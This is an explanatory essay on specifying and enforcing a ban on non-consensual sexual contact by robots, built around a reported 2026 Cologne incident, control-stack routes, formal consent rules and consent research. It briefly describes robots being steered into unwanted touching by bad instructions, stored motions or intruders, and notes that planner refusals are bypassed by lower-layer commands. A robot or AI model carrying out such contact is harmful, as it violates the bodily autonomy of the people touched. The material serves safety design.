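# Preventing robots from performing non-consensual sexual acts: how a prohibition can be specified, built, tested and enforced

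## The problem and the ways it can arise

Robots that can walk, reach and grip can also touch people sexually. A rule against non-consensual sexual acts by robots would forbid such contact unless the touched person has consented. Consent means a free, specific and revocable agreement to the act by someone able to give it. The touched person may be a user, who owns or commands the robot or receives its services, or a bystander, who has no control over it and has agreed to nothing. In October 2026, police in Cologne, Germany, opened an investigation into an alleged act of this kind, which their spokesman described to the Associated Press (2026) as "new territory for us".

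### The Cologne case

Police allege that shortly before midnight on Saturday, 10 October 2026, a robot about 120 centimetres tall came up behind a 16-year-old girl near a fast-food restaurant on a nightlife street, touched her buttocks and repeatedly made thrusting movements towards her. She was standing with two friends aged 17 and 18. The suspects are the robot's 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion. According to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*, they apparently filmed the encounter and streamed it live with their own commentary. The police received a call at 0:20, according to Freund's *Roboter belästigt Minderjährige*, an article for the German broadcaster ZDF. Officers found the suspects nearby with the robot already in the boot of a Volkswagen, and seized the robot and both phones. The police are investigating a suspected insult of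 a sexual nature, a classification that lawyers dispute.

The owner denies the allegation. In a livestream the following Tuesday, he said the robot had swerved to avoid a man and then walked into the girl, but had not grabbed her or thrust against her, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung. He also published a short clip. *Robot zaatakował nastolatkę i zachowywał się nieobyczajnie. Wkroczyła policja* (Spider's Web, 2026) says that in the clip the robot walks up to a young woman standing with friends and bumps into her from behind, and a woman's voice calls for it to stop. The clip shows no thrusting, but it may not cover the whole encounter. CBS News reported that longer videos online appear to show sexually suggestive movements after the contact.

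Where the robot made contact is weak evidence of intent, because a robot of that height that walks into a standing person will meet them at roughly hip level anyway. The thrusting is stronger evidence but not conclusive, since a walking robot that keeps stepping against an obstacle might bump it several times. The owner's earlier streams make a pure collision harder to believe. Süddeutsche Zeitung found that he had invited girls and young women to get to know the robot in those streams, and that when they hugged it as asked, it made obscene movements before an audience of tens of thousands. They had agreed to a hug, and that consent did not cover the movements.

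Much of the press has treated it as settled that a person was controlling the robot. The headline of Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ferngesteuerter Roboter fasst 16-Jähriger auf den Ringen ans Gesäß* (2026) calls it remote-controlled. Koebler (2026), in *There's Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot*, writes that the owner or a friend used the robot to grab the girl, and places the incident in a genre of stunts where men film themselves bothering women. His evidence is weeks of earlier streams, which show that the robot could perform the movements and that its owner found them funny. That is substantial evidence, but it doesn't show who gave the robot which commands that Saturday night. The Associated Press describes other footage in which one of the men shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes sexual gestures, while people nearby laugh. His reaction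 could be surprise or part of the act.

Police are trying to establish whether someone steered the robot remotely, someone programmed its movements beforehand, or the robot acted on its own. Their statement of 12 October does not attribute the behaviour to artificial intelligence or treat it as certain that someone was directing the movements, according to Digitalic's *Robot "arrestato" Colonia per molestie sessuali a una sedicenne* (2026). As of 14 October, the two teenagers were suspects but had not been charged, and police were still analysing the videos.

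Police have not confirmed the robot's model. The magazine *Der Spiegel*, which Spider's Web cites, concluded from the robot's appearance that it was an R1 or R1 Air, small humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. Koebler puts the price at $4,900 to $5,900, depending on the version. Buyers can steer such robots remotely and can program some versions to perform sequences of movements.

The most useful technical opinion on the case so far is based on this last feature. Ralf Beck, a specialist in control and automation engineering at Hochschule Düsseldorf, told Freund that he considers it unlikely that this robot would harass young women without corresponding programming or an instruction. He explained that an owner can teach the robot movements, but someone normally has to trigger them through an app or a remote control. In its subheading, ZDF claimed that the robot cannot act autonomously,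 which is a stronger claim than Beck's quoted words support. His comments are also about harassment, not collisions, so they do not rule out the owner's story that a swerve caused the first contact.

### From command to movement

Knowing roughly how such a robot works makes it easier to follow the dispute over who or what controlled it. Designs differ, but most can be described as a stack of layers, each passing something simpler to the layer below.

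- **Sensors.** Cameras, depth sensors and microphones pick up the surroundings. Other sensors measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body. Software combines the readings into an estimate of where people and objects are and what posture the robot is in.
- **Planner.** This software, often a language model, turns an instruction into a sequence of actions. "Bring me the cup" becomes: walk to the table, reach out, close the hand, walk back.
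- **Motion controller.** Lower-level software turns each action into joint movements and keeps the robot upright, with corrections many times a second.
- **Motors.** Electronics in the joints feed the motors the current they need to produce the movement.

A hand-held remote, or an equivalent phone app, usually connects to the robot's motion controller rather than its planner. When someone pushes the stick forward, the motion controller works out the steps. A button can start a whole sequence stored in the robot's memory. A robot operated this way doesn't need a planner, and a cheap robot may have only a basic one.

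A robot's control software turns instructions into movement in layers, and the meaning of an action gets lost between the top layer and the bottom one. The top layer works with words, and perhaps a camera image in which software has marked a person. The bottom layer works with joint angles, speeds and forces, and the numbers for moving a hand forward 20 centimetres are the same whether it meets a door handle or someone's body. This makes it hard to decide where to put a guardrail, a separate check that blocks a plan or movement that breaks a rule. A check in a high layer can use information about what the action means, but commands that enter lower down bypass it. Placing the check in a low layer covers nearly every command, but leaves it little information to judge them by unless the engineer also supplies data on where people are.

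### Five routes to the same contact

The same non-consensual touch can come about in at least five ways, which differ in where the command starts and which layers of the system it passes through. A safeguard can stop only the commands that pass through its own layer.

| Route | Where it starts | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Live teleoperation | A person with a remote or app | Motion controller, then motors |
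| Stored motion | A sequence made earlier, plus a trigger | Memory, motion controller, motors |
| Bad instruction | Speech or text that the planner accepts | Planner, motion controller, motors |
| Intruder | An outsider who gains control | Whichever layer the outsider reaches, and everything below it |
| Accident or misjudgement | No command to make the contact | Usually sensors, planner, motion controller, motors; sometimes only the last two |

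In **live teleoperation**, a human controls the robot's movements in real time. The operator may choose direction and speed with a simple remote, or use more elaborate equipment that makes the robot's arms copy their own. Either way, the human does the planner's work. Training the robot's language model to refuse every sexual request would make no difference here, because no request reaches the model.

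A **stored motion** is a movement sequence that someone programmed or recorded in advance and that a trigger starts. It is created before anyone knows who will be standing in front of the robot. A thrusting movement is merely tasteless in an empty room, but the same movement may be an assault if a person is within reach. A manufacturer that inspects the movements owners load onto its robots will therefore miss part of the problem, because the file doesn't contain the distance to the nearest person. Stored motions also combine easily with teleoperation. An operator can steer the robot up to somebody with a joystick and then press a button to start the motion, so the two possibilities the Cologne police spokesman named, movements programmed beforehand and control in real time, could both be true.

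A **bad instruction** goes through the planner, and only on robots that turn speech or text into actions. Watson's *Roboter begrapscht 16-Jährige in Köln* reports that Unitree advertises the model in question as responding to voice commands and having an AI function, although that alone does not establish that a spoken sentence could make it touch someone. The instruction may be openly sexual, or it may sound harmless. For example, a planner told to hug everyone in a queue could make the robot embrace people who had not agreed to it. The planner is the only layer with access to the wording of the request, so it is the natural place for a refusal.

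An **intruder** is someone other than the user who takes control of the robot, for instance over its wireless connection or with a stolen password. The user may then be as surprised as the person touched. How much protection remains depends on the intruder's level of access. Someone with a stolen password faces the same checks as the owner, while someone who can replace the robot's software may be able to remove those checks. CBS News does not list hacking among the possibilities for Cologne.

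That leaves **accidents and misjudgements**, where an autonomous robot makes the contact without being told to. The clearest candidate dates from March 2024, when a male-looking humanoid at a technology event in Riyadh appeared to touch the back of a female reporter's jacket with its hand. SBS News' *로봇이 성추행하고 SNS 생중계"…독일을 발칵 뒤집은 사건* reports the response of the manufacturer, QSS, which said that the robot had operated autonomously and that a review of the footage had found no deviation from expected behaviour. SBS News still calls the episode a malfunction. If QSS is right, the robot behaved as built, and the design had no provision against its hand ending up there. For a designer that is worse than a malfunction, because it can't be solved by fixing a broken part.

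The Cologne owner's version belongs only partly under this heading. If the robot was choosing its own path when it swerved, its sensors or planner misjudged the space. If someone was steering, the operator made the mistake, and the case falls under teleoperation. His denial, like the accusation, therefore depends on who or what was controlling the robot, which is still unknown.

The routes look alike to an onlooker, so witnesses and investigators have trouble telling which one led to a given contact. An event log, which is a protected record of commands, sensor data and movements, could show this. In Cologne, the police have the robot, two phones and video footage. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports only that analysis of this evidence may reveal whether and how someone trained or steered the robot.

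The table shows that a manufacturer cannot rely only on a model that refuses requests, the most familiar safeguard in AI products, because refusal happens in the planner. Teleoperation bypasses the planner, and a stored motion usually does too. These two routes also best fit Beck's description of the Cologne robot. All five routes pass through the motion controller and the motors, so a limit on movement there has the widest reach, although the information available at that level is poor.

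### What is on the market

If the press has identified the model correctly, the robot in Cologne is an ordinary consumer product at the cheap end of its range, and a 16-year-old owned one. It has also been on sale in Hungary since September 2026 for four million forints, according to Qubit's *Tinilányt zaklató robotot kapcsolt le a rendőrség Kölnben* (2026). The owner has stressed that his robot lacks realistic hands, which may affect whether it could grab anyone but hardly affects whether it could touch them.

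Larger robots are much stronger but not yet reliable. Unitree unveiled the H2-X in October 2026 with a video in which it kicks in a car door and lifts the front of a vehicle. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported that a day later, during a kung fu demonstration, the robot failed a side flip, stumbled and lost part of a leg. Unitree intends it for security and emergency rescue, where it would work close to people who have not chosen to be near it. A robot that loses its balance can land on any part of a person nearby, and checking its plans will not prevent that.

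Fully animated sex robots did not exist as of 2026. Products sold under that name are closer to dolls, some with a moving head and a voice. For now, the practical risk comes from general-purpose robots. A machine can be used for a sexual act even if it was not built for sex, and a rule limited to products sold for sexual purposes would not have covered the robot in Cologne.

A prohibition on non-consensual sexual acts by robots protects the person the robot touches. It does not depend on resolving the older debate about sex robots, which concerns what humans do to machines: whether sex with a robot harms the person who has it, encourages contempt for women, or could ever wrong the robot.

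## Writing the prohibition as a rule a machine can check

Software can enforce a prohibition only if it can tell, from the data it has at that moment, whether the robot is complying. It can't do this with "Robots must not sexually assault people", because it would first have to judge what counts as assault. A usable rule breaks that judgement into things a program can measure or look up: whom the robot is touching, where on the body, for what purpose, and whether that person has agreed.

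### Why "do no harm" is the wrong rule

The best-known rule for robots is the First Law from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Lin, in *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?*, explains that this law isn't broad enough to cover sexual contact, because harming someone is different from wronging them. Someone who secretly reads your diary and never uses what they learn has wronged you, although it is hard to say how they harmed you. Harm can also occur without a wrong, as when a boxer knocks out your tooth within the rules.

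Unwanted sexual touching often resembles the diary case. A hand on someone's buttocks through clothing may leave no mark, and a force sensor might register less force than it would in a crowded tram. If the Cologne police have the facts right, a robot with a perfect injury detector could have found no injury, and so nothing it needed to stop.

In other cases the First Law is too strict. Gizmodo asked a panel of academics whether a robot for consensual sadomasochism would break it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, compared the case to boxing. The law defines battery as unwanted touching that is harmful or offensive, and a boxer has agreed to be punched. He added that a robot that could never cause pain couldn't drag an injured person out of a burning building. The philosopher Tom Sorell disagreed about the sexual case, arguing that an injury is still an injury when the person enjoys it, so a robot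 that inflicts one on command breaks Asimov's law. Sorell probably has the better reading of Asimov's wording, which is a reason to word the prohibition differently. Under a rule about consent, nobody has to decide whether welcome pain counts as harm. Limits on force are still necessary, because a robot could crack the ribs of someone who agreed only to a hug.

If a designer widened the definition of "harm" to include humiliation and gave the robot a catalogue of such harms, the catalogue would still have to refer to consent, because whether a hand on the thigh humiliates someone depends largely on whether they agreed to it. The catalogue would also have to refer to purpose, since a surgeon's incision is part of treatment but the same cut made with no medical purpose is a stabbing.

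The "inaction" half of the First Law is also a problem because it gives robots a duty to intervene, and so reasons to take hold of people. A ban on contact is more practical because a robot can nearly always comply by standing still.

### What counts as consent

The common law historically defined rape by force and expected a woman to resist as hard as she physically could. European law has moved towards defining it by consent. In *M.C. v. Bulgaria* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that states must punish non-consensual sexual acts even where the victim did not physically resist. Article 36 of the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, requires consent to be given voluntarily, as a result of the person's free will, and judged in light of the circumstances. National definitions differ, but four elements recur, and a machine can check some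 of them much better than others.

- **Capacity.** Laws set an age of consent, and many treat people who are asleep, unconscious or seriously drunk as unable to agree. A robot can check the age in a verified account. It has no such record for a stranger.
- **Freedom.** Agreement under threat, or to someone who abuses a position of power, is not valid. A robot will rarely have evidence of this, because the threat may have come an hour earlier in another room.
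- **A specific act.** Agreement to one act does not extend to the next. This is the easiest element to store, since a record can name a part of the body and a purpose.
- **Withdrawal.** People may change their minds partway through. A robot can react quickly to a withdrawal, provided its software recognises it.

A "yes" stored in a robot's memory is therefore decent evidence of what someone agreed to and when, but much weaker evidence that they were able and free to agree.

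Lawyers also disagree about how a person must express consent. Anderson's 2005 law review article *Negotiating Sex* describes two existing proposals and adds a third. Under the No Model, which she takes from Susan Estrich's book *Real Rape*, the law presumes consent until someone says "no". Stephen Schulhofer's Yes Model requires affirmative permission, by words or conduct. Anderson's own Negotiation Model requires partners to discuss penetration and agree to it beforehand. They must do so verbally unless they have a history together that lets them read each other's behaviour reliably.

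A robot that followed the No Model would only need to recognise a refusal. Anderson objects that many people freeze during a sexual assault and can neither speak nor move, so this robot would keep touching someone who had frozen. The Yes Model would require a robot to interpret conduct. Anderson cites studies in which men consistently saw sexual intent in women's behaviour where there was none, and a robot would have to be more accurate than those men. Under the Negotiation Model, the robot would ask a specific question, wait, store the answer and treat silence as a refusal. This suits a machine because it requires more talking and less interpretation.

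Parts of the model do not transfer to robots. Anderson wants a real exchange between two people with desires of their own, but a robot has no desires, so only the procedure of question and answer is left. She also limits the duty to penetration, and recalls in a footnote that the press ridiculed Antioch College for requiring consent to each romantic step. A rule for robots can be stricter, because it is little trouble for a machine to ask before washing somebody. For the same reason, the rule can drop her exception for couples with an established custom and have a robot ask even a resident it has washed two hundred times.

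### Three designs and six cases

Each design compared here starts with a list of protected regions, the parts of the body that the robot may not touch, or may not touch without confirmation. Confirmation means an explicit signal of agreement that the robot records before contact. The first design is a flat ban with no exceptions. The second lifts the ban once the person to be touched has confirmed. The third lifts it when the software infers consent from the person's words, posture or behaviour.

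| Case | Flat ban | Lifted by confirmation | Lifted by inferred consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger in the street | Blocks contact | Blocks contact without a "yes", but the question itself may be harassment | Blocks contact only if the software reads the stranger correctly |
| User who asks for contact | Refuses a lawful wish | Allows what the user confirmed | Allows it, and may go further than the user asked |
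| Bathing in a care home | Prevents a proper wash | Allows it after a question | Allows it, and may mistake habit for consent |
| Medical examination | Prevents some examinations | Allows the examination the patient confirmed | May take a patient lying still as agreement |
| Rescue | May block a life-saving grip | Blocks it too if the person is unconscious | Has no consent to infer if the person is unconscious |
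| Person with dementia | Prevents intimate care | May accept a "yes" the person cannot validly give | May mistake calm for consent |

A flat ban on touching anyone's protected regions works best in the street. A cheap consumer robot has no good reason to make such contact, so a permanent ban would barely limit its usefulness. In a care home, the same ban would make the robot useless for washing people, and staff would want the ban switched off.

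Inferring consent from behavior is least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. Software looking for signs of consent in the Cologne owner's earlier livestreams would have found girls and young women hugging the robot, and it might have treated the hugs as consent to other contact. In the medical case, a patient who has agreed only to an abdominal examination may be undressed, still and cooperative, and the software could count all of this as consent to something else.

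Asking for confirmation works well in the cases of the user, the bath and the examination. But a robot that approaches strangers in the street and asks for intimate contact is harassing them even if it accepts every refusal, so robots in public places should follow the flat ban and never ask.

Rescue and dementia are difficult for every design because the person being touched may be unable to consent. It is more honest to write a separate exception for rescue than to pretend that an unconscious person has agreed, which would make the word "consent" meaningless. The exception applies only while the danger lasts and covers only the contact that the grip requires, and the robot records its use in the event log.

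Dementia is more difficult because capacity to consent can vary with the day and the decision. A resident may understand a question about washing her back but not a sexual proposal. Whoever has legal authority over her care could approve washing in advance. The robot would still ask each time, and if she refused or pulled away, it would stop and fetch a human carer. Nobody else's approval should unlock a protected region for a sexual purpose.

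A cautious design would still let software infer from a flinch or a turned shoulder that a person wants the contact to stop, and withdraw the robot's permission even if she has said "yes", but it would never grant permission by inference. Wrongly inferring consent may result in an assault, whereas wrongly stopping means she has to answer another question.

### Whose agreement, and what a contact rule misses

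Discussions of sex robots usually assume that the person giving the orders is also the person the robot touches. Lin argues that a robot that carries on despite someone's protests commits two wrongs, because it also breaks Asimov's Second Law, which requires robots to obey human orders. That argument works when the protester is the user, but the girl in Cologne was a bystander. A confirmation button on the owner's phone would not have protected her, because the owner could have pressed it himself.

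The agreement therefore has to come from the person the robot would touch, through a channel that links the answer to that person. Even in private, a husband cannot confirm for his wife, and a care worker cannot confirm for a resident. If the robot can't establish who said "yes", it should treat the answer as a "no".

A rule about contact also leaves out gestures. The thrusting alleged in Cologne would not have broken a contact rule if the robot had stayed a hand's breadth away from the girl, however frightening or degrading she found it. Widening the rule to cover "sexual gestures" would bring back the vagueness that made "assault" unusable, because the same hip movement can be part of a dance. A second, narrower rule could block a list of stored motions while anyone is within a set distance. It would block some harmless dances and miss movements that an operator improvises by remote control,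 so it is better kept separate to prevent its errors from affecting the contact rule.

### The rule in formal terms

The rule is then that whenever the robot touches person *p* in protected region *r*, a valid consent record must exist for *p*, *r* and the purpose of the contact. If *p* withdraws consent, contact must end within a set time. A record is valid if *p* gave it, it names the region and the purpose, it has not expired, *p* has not withdrawn it, and nothing on file shows that *p* is unable to consent.

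Read literally, the two halves contradict each other. Withdrawal makes the record invalid at once, so the robot would break the first half during the time the second half allows for letting go. Separate rules for starting and continuing remove the contradiction. Let *V(p, r, u, t)* mean that a valid record for person *p*, region *r* and purpose *u* exists at time *t*, and let *d* be the time limit for letting go.

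- **Start:** if the robot begins to touch *p* in *r* for purpose *u* at time *t*, then *V(p, r, u, t)* must hold.
- **Continue:** if the robot is touching *p* in *r* for purpose *u* at time *t*, then *V(p, r, u, s)* must hold for some moment *s* between *t − d* and *t*.

The second line prohibits contact more than *d* after the record was last valid. If *d* is one second and the person withdraws consent at noon, contact one and a half seconds later breaks the rule. A change of purpose counts as a new start, because otherwise the robot could use the one-second allowance to switch from washing to something the person never agreed to.

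A person can also back into a robot that is standing still, and no software can prevent that. A rule that forbade such contact would be what engineers call unrealisable, meaning that no implementation could satisfy it. The start condition should therefore apply only to contact that the robot's own movement causes. After any other contact, the robot has *d* to move away. The collision the Cologne owner describes would still break the rule if it reached a protected region, because the robot's movement caused it.

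Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, did this kind of translation for a robot that helps people dress. They began with 146 plain-language requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct formal ones. Their tool, NASA's FRET, translates sentences in a restricted form of English into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always", "before" and "within 30 seconds". About 70 per cent of the formal requirements concern either an immediate reaction or the order of events. The consent rule needs both, because consent must be recorded before the robot makes contact and the robot must retreat immediately if consent is withdrawn.

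Vague words in the requirements had to be replaced with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five ticks of the system's clock in another, while "high accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures drew on the laboratory experience of an expert in robot-assisted dressing. They would be poor choices for a rule against non-consensual sexual acts, because a robot could keep its hand on someone for 30 seconds after they wanted it removed, or fail to recognise "stop" one time in ten.

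One of the dressing requirements, that the robot must immediately stop moving when it loses track of the user, is close to what a consent rule needs. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that "immediately" refers to the same step in the logic, so it does not prove that the physical machine reacts without delay. A robot hand that stops on someone's groin is still touching it, so the consent rule has to require the robot to end contact.

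Suppose a robot is helping a care-home resident to wash. It asks whether it may wash her back, which is not a protected region, and she agrees. At 8:04 it asks whether it may wash between her legs. She says yes, and the robot stores her identity, the region, the purpose "washing", the time and an expiry ten minutes later. Contact begins at 8:05. A minute later she says, "No, leave it." Her refusal invalidates the record, and the robot must move its hand clear of the region within one second. Its other arm stays on her shoulder to steady her, because she might fall.

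If she says nothing but steam fogs the camera, the robot can no longer tell which part of her body its hand is on, so it should retreat as if she had withdrawn consent. If a care worker then takes over by remote control and steers the hand back, the command has no stated purpose and cannot match any consent record. The guardrail blocks the movement until someone states the purpose and the resident answers a new request for consent. Even when all of this works, it does not show that she felt free to refuse the first time, since she may have said yes because the staff were in a hurry.

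### Finding rules that collide

A care robot has to follow this rule alongside many others, which nurses, lawyers and engineers may have written to address different concerns. The SLEEC method, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, is a way to write down such rules and check them against one another. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages. Developers list what the robot can sense and do, draw up rules with the people affected, check the rules for faults, build them into the robot, and verify that it complies.

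Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless some condition holds". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. When the user tells it to open the curtains, it opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. The order matters, because the last exception that applies wins. A consent rule in this form might run:

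> When the robot is about to touch a protected region, it may proceed only if a valid record of consent exists. If the person withdraws consent, the robot lets go within one second.

Adding "unless a rescue is under way" at the end would make rescue outrank a refusal. That may be right in a fire, but a false "rescue" setting could then override anyone's refusal, so that setting would need stronger protection than any other part of the rule.

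Calinescu and colleagues show how two rules can conflict, using the example of a robot that assists a person at home. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. If the person is lying on the floor, it must also call for help, but if the person does not assent, it must not call for several minutes. When the alarm sounds shortly after someone has fallen and refused help, the robot cannot obey both rules. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute, which leaves time to respond to the fire.

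That repair is reasonable for a phone call but would be dangerous for touch, because it would let a robot try again a minute after a person says "no". In a consent rule, a refusal should stand until the person herself gives a new agreement.

The same example has a second fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the original rule would have stopped the robot from calling help for the people who need it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by counting a refusal only if the person is responsive, which the robot needs some way to check. Copying this fix into a contact rule would be a serious mistake, because it would loosen the limits on touching an unresponsive person. When a person is unresponsive, the robot should be allowed to touch a protected region only to rescue them.

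Rules can also conflict when someone withdraws consent during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect. One rule requires the monitoring to stop and another requires it to continue, so the controller gets stuck. If this happened while a robot was touching someone, its hand might stay in place. Withdrawal of consent therefore has to take priority over finishing the task, and the robot needs a safe way to abandon each task.

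*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial measure of how often careful people miss such faults. The researchers ran an automated checker on 233 rules from nine projects after the project teams had reviewed the rules by hand. The checker found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations and 38 gaps that could allow undesirable behaviour. For one project, a dressing and basic-care robot with 31 rules and 39 "unless" clauses, it found one conflict and one real gap, and raised three false alarms. The rule writers and the checker's developers worked in separate groups but were all co-authors, so an outside team might find the checker harder to use.

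The search for gaps is probably the most useful check for this prohibition. A designer describes an event that must never happen, such as contact with a protected region when only the user has confirmed. The checker looks for a sequence of events that obeys every rule but still leads to that event. If it finds one, the designer can see which steps led to the contact and add the missing condition. The checker searches only for the dangers someone has described, using the events and measurements in the rules. If nobody has included gestures, it can approve a complete set of contact rules that still lets a robot thrust at a stranger from a few centimetres away.

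## Whether a robot can recognise consent

A rule that accepts only an explicit "yes" assumes that software cannot reliably infer people's wishes from their behaviour. But David Levy, a writer on artificial intelligence, predicted in 2020 that within a decade or two robots would be able to judge whether a partner consents from her words and body language, and do so better than people can. If he is right, robots will need to stop and ask only until then.

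### Levy's proposal

Levy starts from script theory, the psychological idea that much of human behaviour follows familiar sequences. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson turned such sequences into data that a program could use. In their standard example, a restaurant customer finds a table, sits down, waits for the waiter, orders and eats. With this script, a program can predict that a customer who has just sat down will probably want to order soon. A sexual script is such a sequence for a date or a sexual encounter, and Levy's robot would use these scripts roughly as follows.

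1. Software extracts a very large number of scripts from books and other media about relationships and sex, and puts the events in each one in order.
2. People vet the sources, or every single script, to keep prejudice out of the collection.
3. During an encounter, the robot looks for scripts that resemble what is happening. From these it predicts what usually comes next and what a given cue usually means in those circumstances.
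4. It records how this particular partner reacts and adjusts its predictions for her.
5. It keeps monitoring her throughout, because she may change her mind.

Levy acknowledges that scripts mislead people, citing a doctoral thesis by Katlyn Gangi, who warns that people who rely on them may overestimate a partner's interest and miss signs that don't fit the expected story. He replies that a person knows only a handful of scripts, while a robot could hold a vast collection, including many in which a smile was only polite. A robot also doesn't get drunk, and it can keep a record of every earlier refusal by the same partner. Levy expects Anderson's Negotiation Model, which involves explicit discussion beforehand, to suit the script approach very well. In the best version of his proposal, the robot would talk a good deal with its partner and use the scripts to interpret the answers.

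Some scripts show a protest giving way to consent. Levy himself reproduces one that Heather Littleton and colleagues assembled from survey answers. In it, a man and a woman drink, he compliments her, she protests in words and then physically, he persuades her, and she nods or says "okay". Software that learned this sequence as typical would treat a protest as a stage on the way to a "yes", and so would predict consent when it ought to stop. Reviewers could delete that script, but they would also have to delete a good deal of romantic fiction, and each removal would reduce the robot's advantage in quantity.

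Learning from each partner is harder still. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies the law of consent to robots and explains that actual consent is a state of mind. Words and gestures are only evidence of it. The robot can record what its partner did but not whether she was willing. A complaint gives it a clear example of a mistake, but if she says nothing, it will probably store the encounter as a success, which will raise its confidence the next time the same situation arises.

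### How people signal consent and misread it

Levy measures his robot against human performance, which is a low standard. *I Wouldn't Believe Her at First*, a study of young people in Nairobi, summarises earlier research which found that young people mostly communicate consent through implicit cues and often find direct questions awkward or even taboo.

Even people in committed relationships misjudge how their partners signal consent. In *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships*, Willis, Murray and Jozkowski (2021) separately questioned both members of 28 couples, who had been together for three years on average, about the last time they had had intercourse. Each person marked which of five kinds of cue they had used and which their partner had used. Their perceptions matched the partner's own account 73.2 per cent of the time for explicit words, 66.1 per cent for direct actions, 58.9 per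 cent for subtle actions and 55.4 per cent for verbal hints. The paper describes this as slightly better than chance.

These errors concern the cues, not consent itself. Most participants reported strong feelings of willingness, and a man can know that his girlfriend wants sex while misremembering how she showed it. The result still counts against learning from cues, because two people who were both present often disagreed about which cues there had been. Participants also relied heavily on background knowledge. The researchers listed twelve facts about their relationship as possible signs of willingness, and at least 87.5 per cent endorsed ten of them. The list included having had sex before, and a robot that used that fact would be treating past consent as present consent.

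People do worse with strangers. *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness* (Samara, Roth and Kret, 2021) analysed 277 four-minute speed dates among 67 people and found that participants could not reliably tell whether the other person wanted a second date. Men were less accurate when they were interested themselves, and then tended to see interest that wasn't there. Sexual arousal seems to make men's judgement worse. *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes* (Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt, 2026) found that aroused men rely too much on global cues when judging flirtation. The speed-dating result also concerns interest in a second date, which is very different from agreeing to be touched.

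Levy would give his robots an artificial libido and let them refine their seduction technique with experience. Although a robot has no arousal to distort its judgement, training that rewards the software when an encounter leads to sex will push its estimates in the same direction as those of the interested men.

The software would also need examples labelled as consent or refusal, and people disagree about how to label them. *Beliefs and Violent Behavior in Interpersonal Relationships of Young Adults* reviews a study of 550 people by King and colleagues, in which 43.1 per cent of the women judged every listed combination of non-verbal behaviours to be definitely not consent, compared with 20.3 per cent of the men. A model trained on the men's answers would therefore classify behaviour as consent more often than one trained on the women's, and more data of the same kind would not settle which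 model was right.

Readers also tend to add up weak signs of consent. *Sexual Consent Perceptions of a Fictional Vignette* describes an experiment with an eleven-part story about two people who flirt in public and later have sex in private. With each new cue, readers thought it more likely that both were willing, even without an explicit agreement. Matching events against scripts works in much the same way and has the same weakness, because an assault can follow the same flirting and the same walk home.

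People are better at noticing a refusal. In *The Effectiveness of Affirmative Sexual Consent Cues*, Upadhyay, Lavis and Proeve (2025) gave students one of three versions of a scene in which a woman initiates sex with a man. In one version he pushes her away and shakes his head. In another he only avoids her eyes, looks uninterested and tries to keep his clothes on. In the third he gives no clear signal. Students rated both refusals as about equally non-consensual, with average scores near 26.5, against 35.0 for the version without signals. Men gave higher ratings than women across the three versions, though only 36 men took part. Most students recognised even faint signs of refusal, but they leaned towards "yes" when there were no signs. That fits the cautious design, which lets software infer a refusal but never consent.

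Nobody knows how well these findings apply to older people. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (Obrecht and Agrillo, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of men who mistake friendliness for sexual interest. The participants' average age was 22.9, and the review found no attempt to replicate the effect in people over 40. In some results, men in long relationships instead underestimated their partner's interest. A robot in a care home would be working with people this research hardly covers.

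### Why stillness is not agreement

The absence of resistance is an especially dangerous cue for a robot to learn as a sign of consent, because a frightened person may be unable to resist. In tonic immobility, an involuntary state brought on by fear, a person cannot move and often cannot speak. *Tonic immobility during sexual assault* (Möller, Söndergaard and Helström, 2017) reports on 298 women who had come to an emergency clinic in Stockholm after a rape or attempted rape. They answered a questionnaire about how far they had felt paralysed, been unable to move though unrestrained, or been unable to call out. Their scores indicated significant immobility in 69.8 per cent and extreme immobility in 47.7 per cent.

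The women answered from memory, on average 19 days after the assault, and only 317 of the 1,047 eligible patients agreed to take part, so the true rate among all patients could be higher or lower. Earlier, smaller studies found rates between 37 and 52 per cent. Even at 37 per cent, a robot that stopped only when someone resisted would not stop for a large share of the people it assaulted.

This immobility also has a plausible neural explanation. Dhawan and Haggard (2023), in *Neuroscience evidence counters rape myth*, argue that fear and threat can block the brain circuits that control voluntary action. The people affected are not choosing to stay still, so their stillness does not indicate what they want. Möller and colleagues also found that women with extreme immobility had roughly twice the odds of having been sexually assaulted before. Someone who has been assaulted before may therefore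 be less able to show a robot that it should stop.

Freezing can also coincide with other conditions that remove the capacity to consent. *Unconscious or for Other Reasons Incapable of Resisting* examines 67 Norwegian court verdicts, of which 11 mention a freeze reaction, always together with intoxication, sleep or both. In one of these 11 cases, a stranger assaulted a woman at a busy bus stop in Oslo. She described her body as stiff and paralysed, yet according to the verdict she turned away, cried and said something like "stop". A robot should react to any one of those signs. Other people who freeze may show none of them, and a camera will then struggle to distinguish a frozen person from a sleeping or relaxed one.

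### What machines can read from faces, voices and posture

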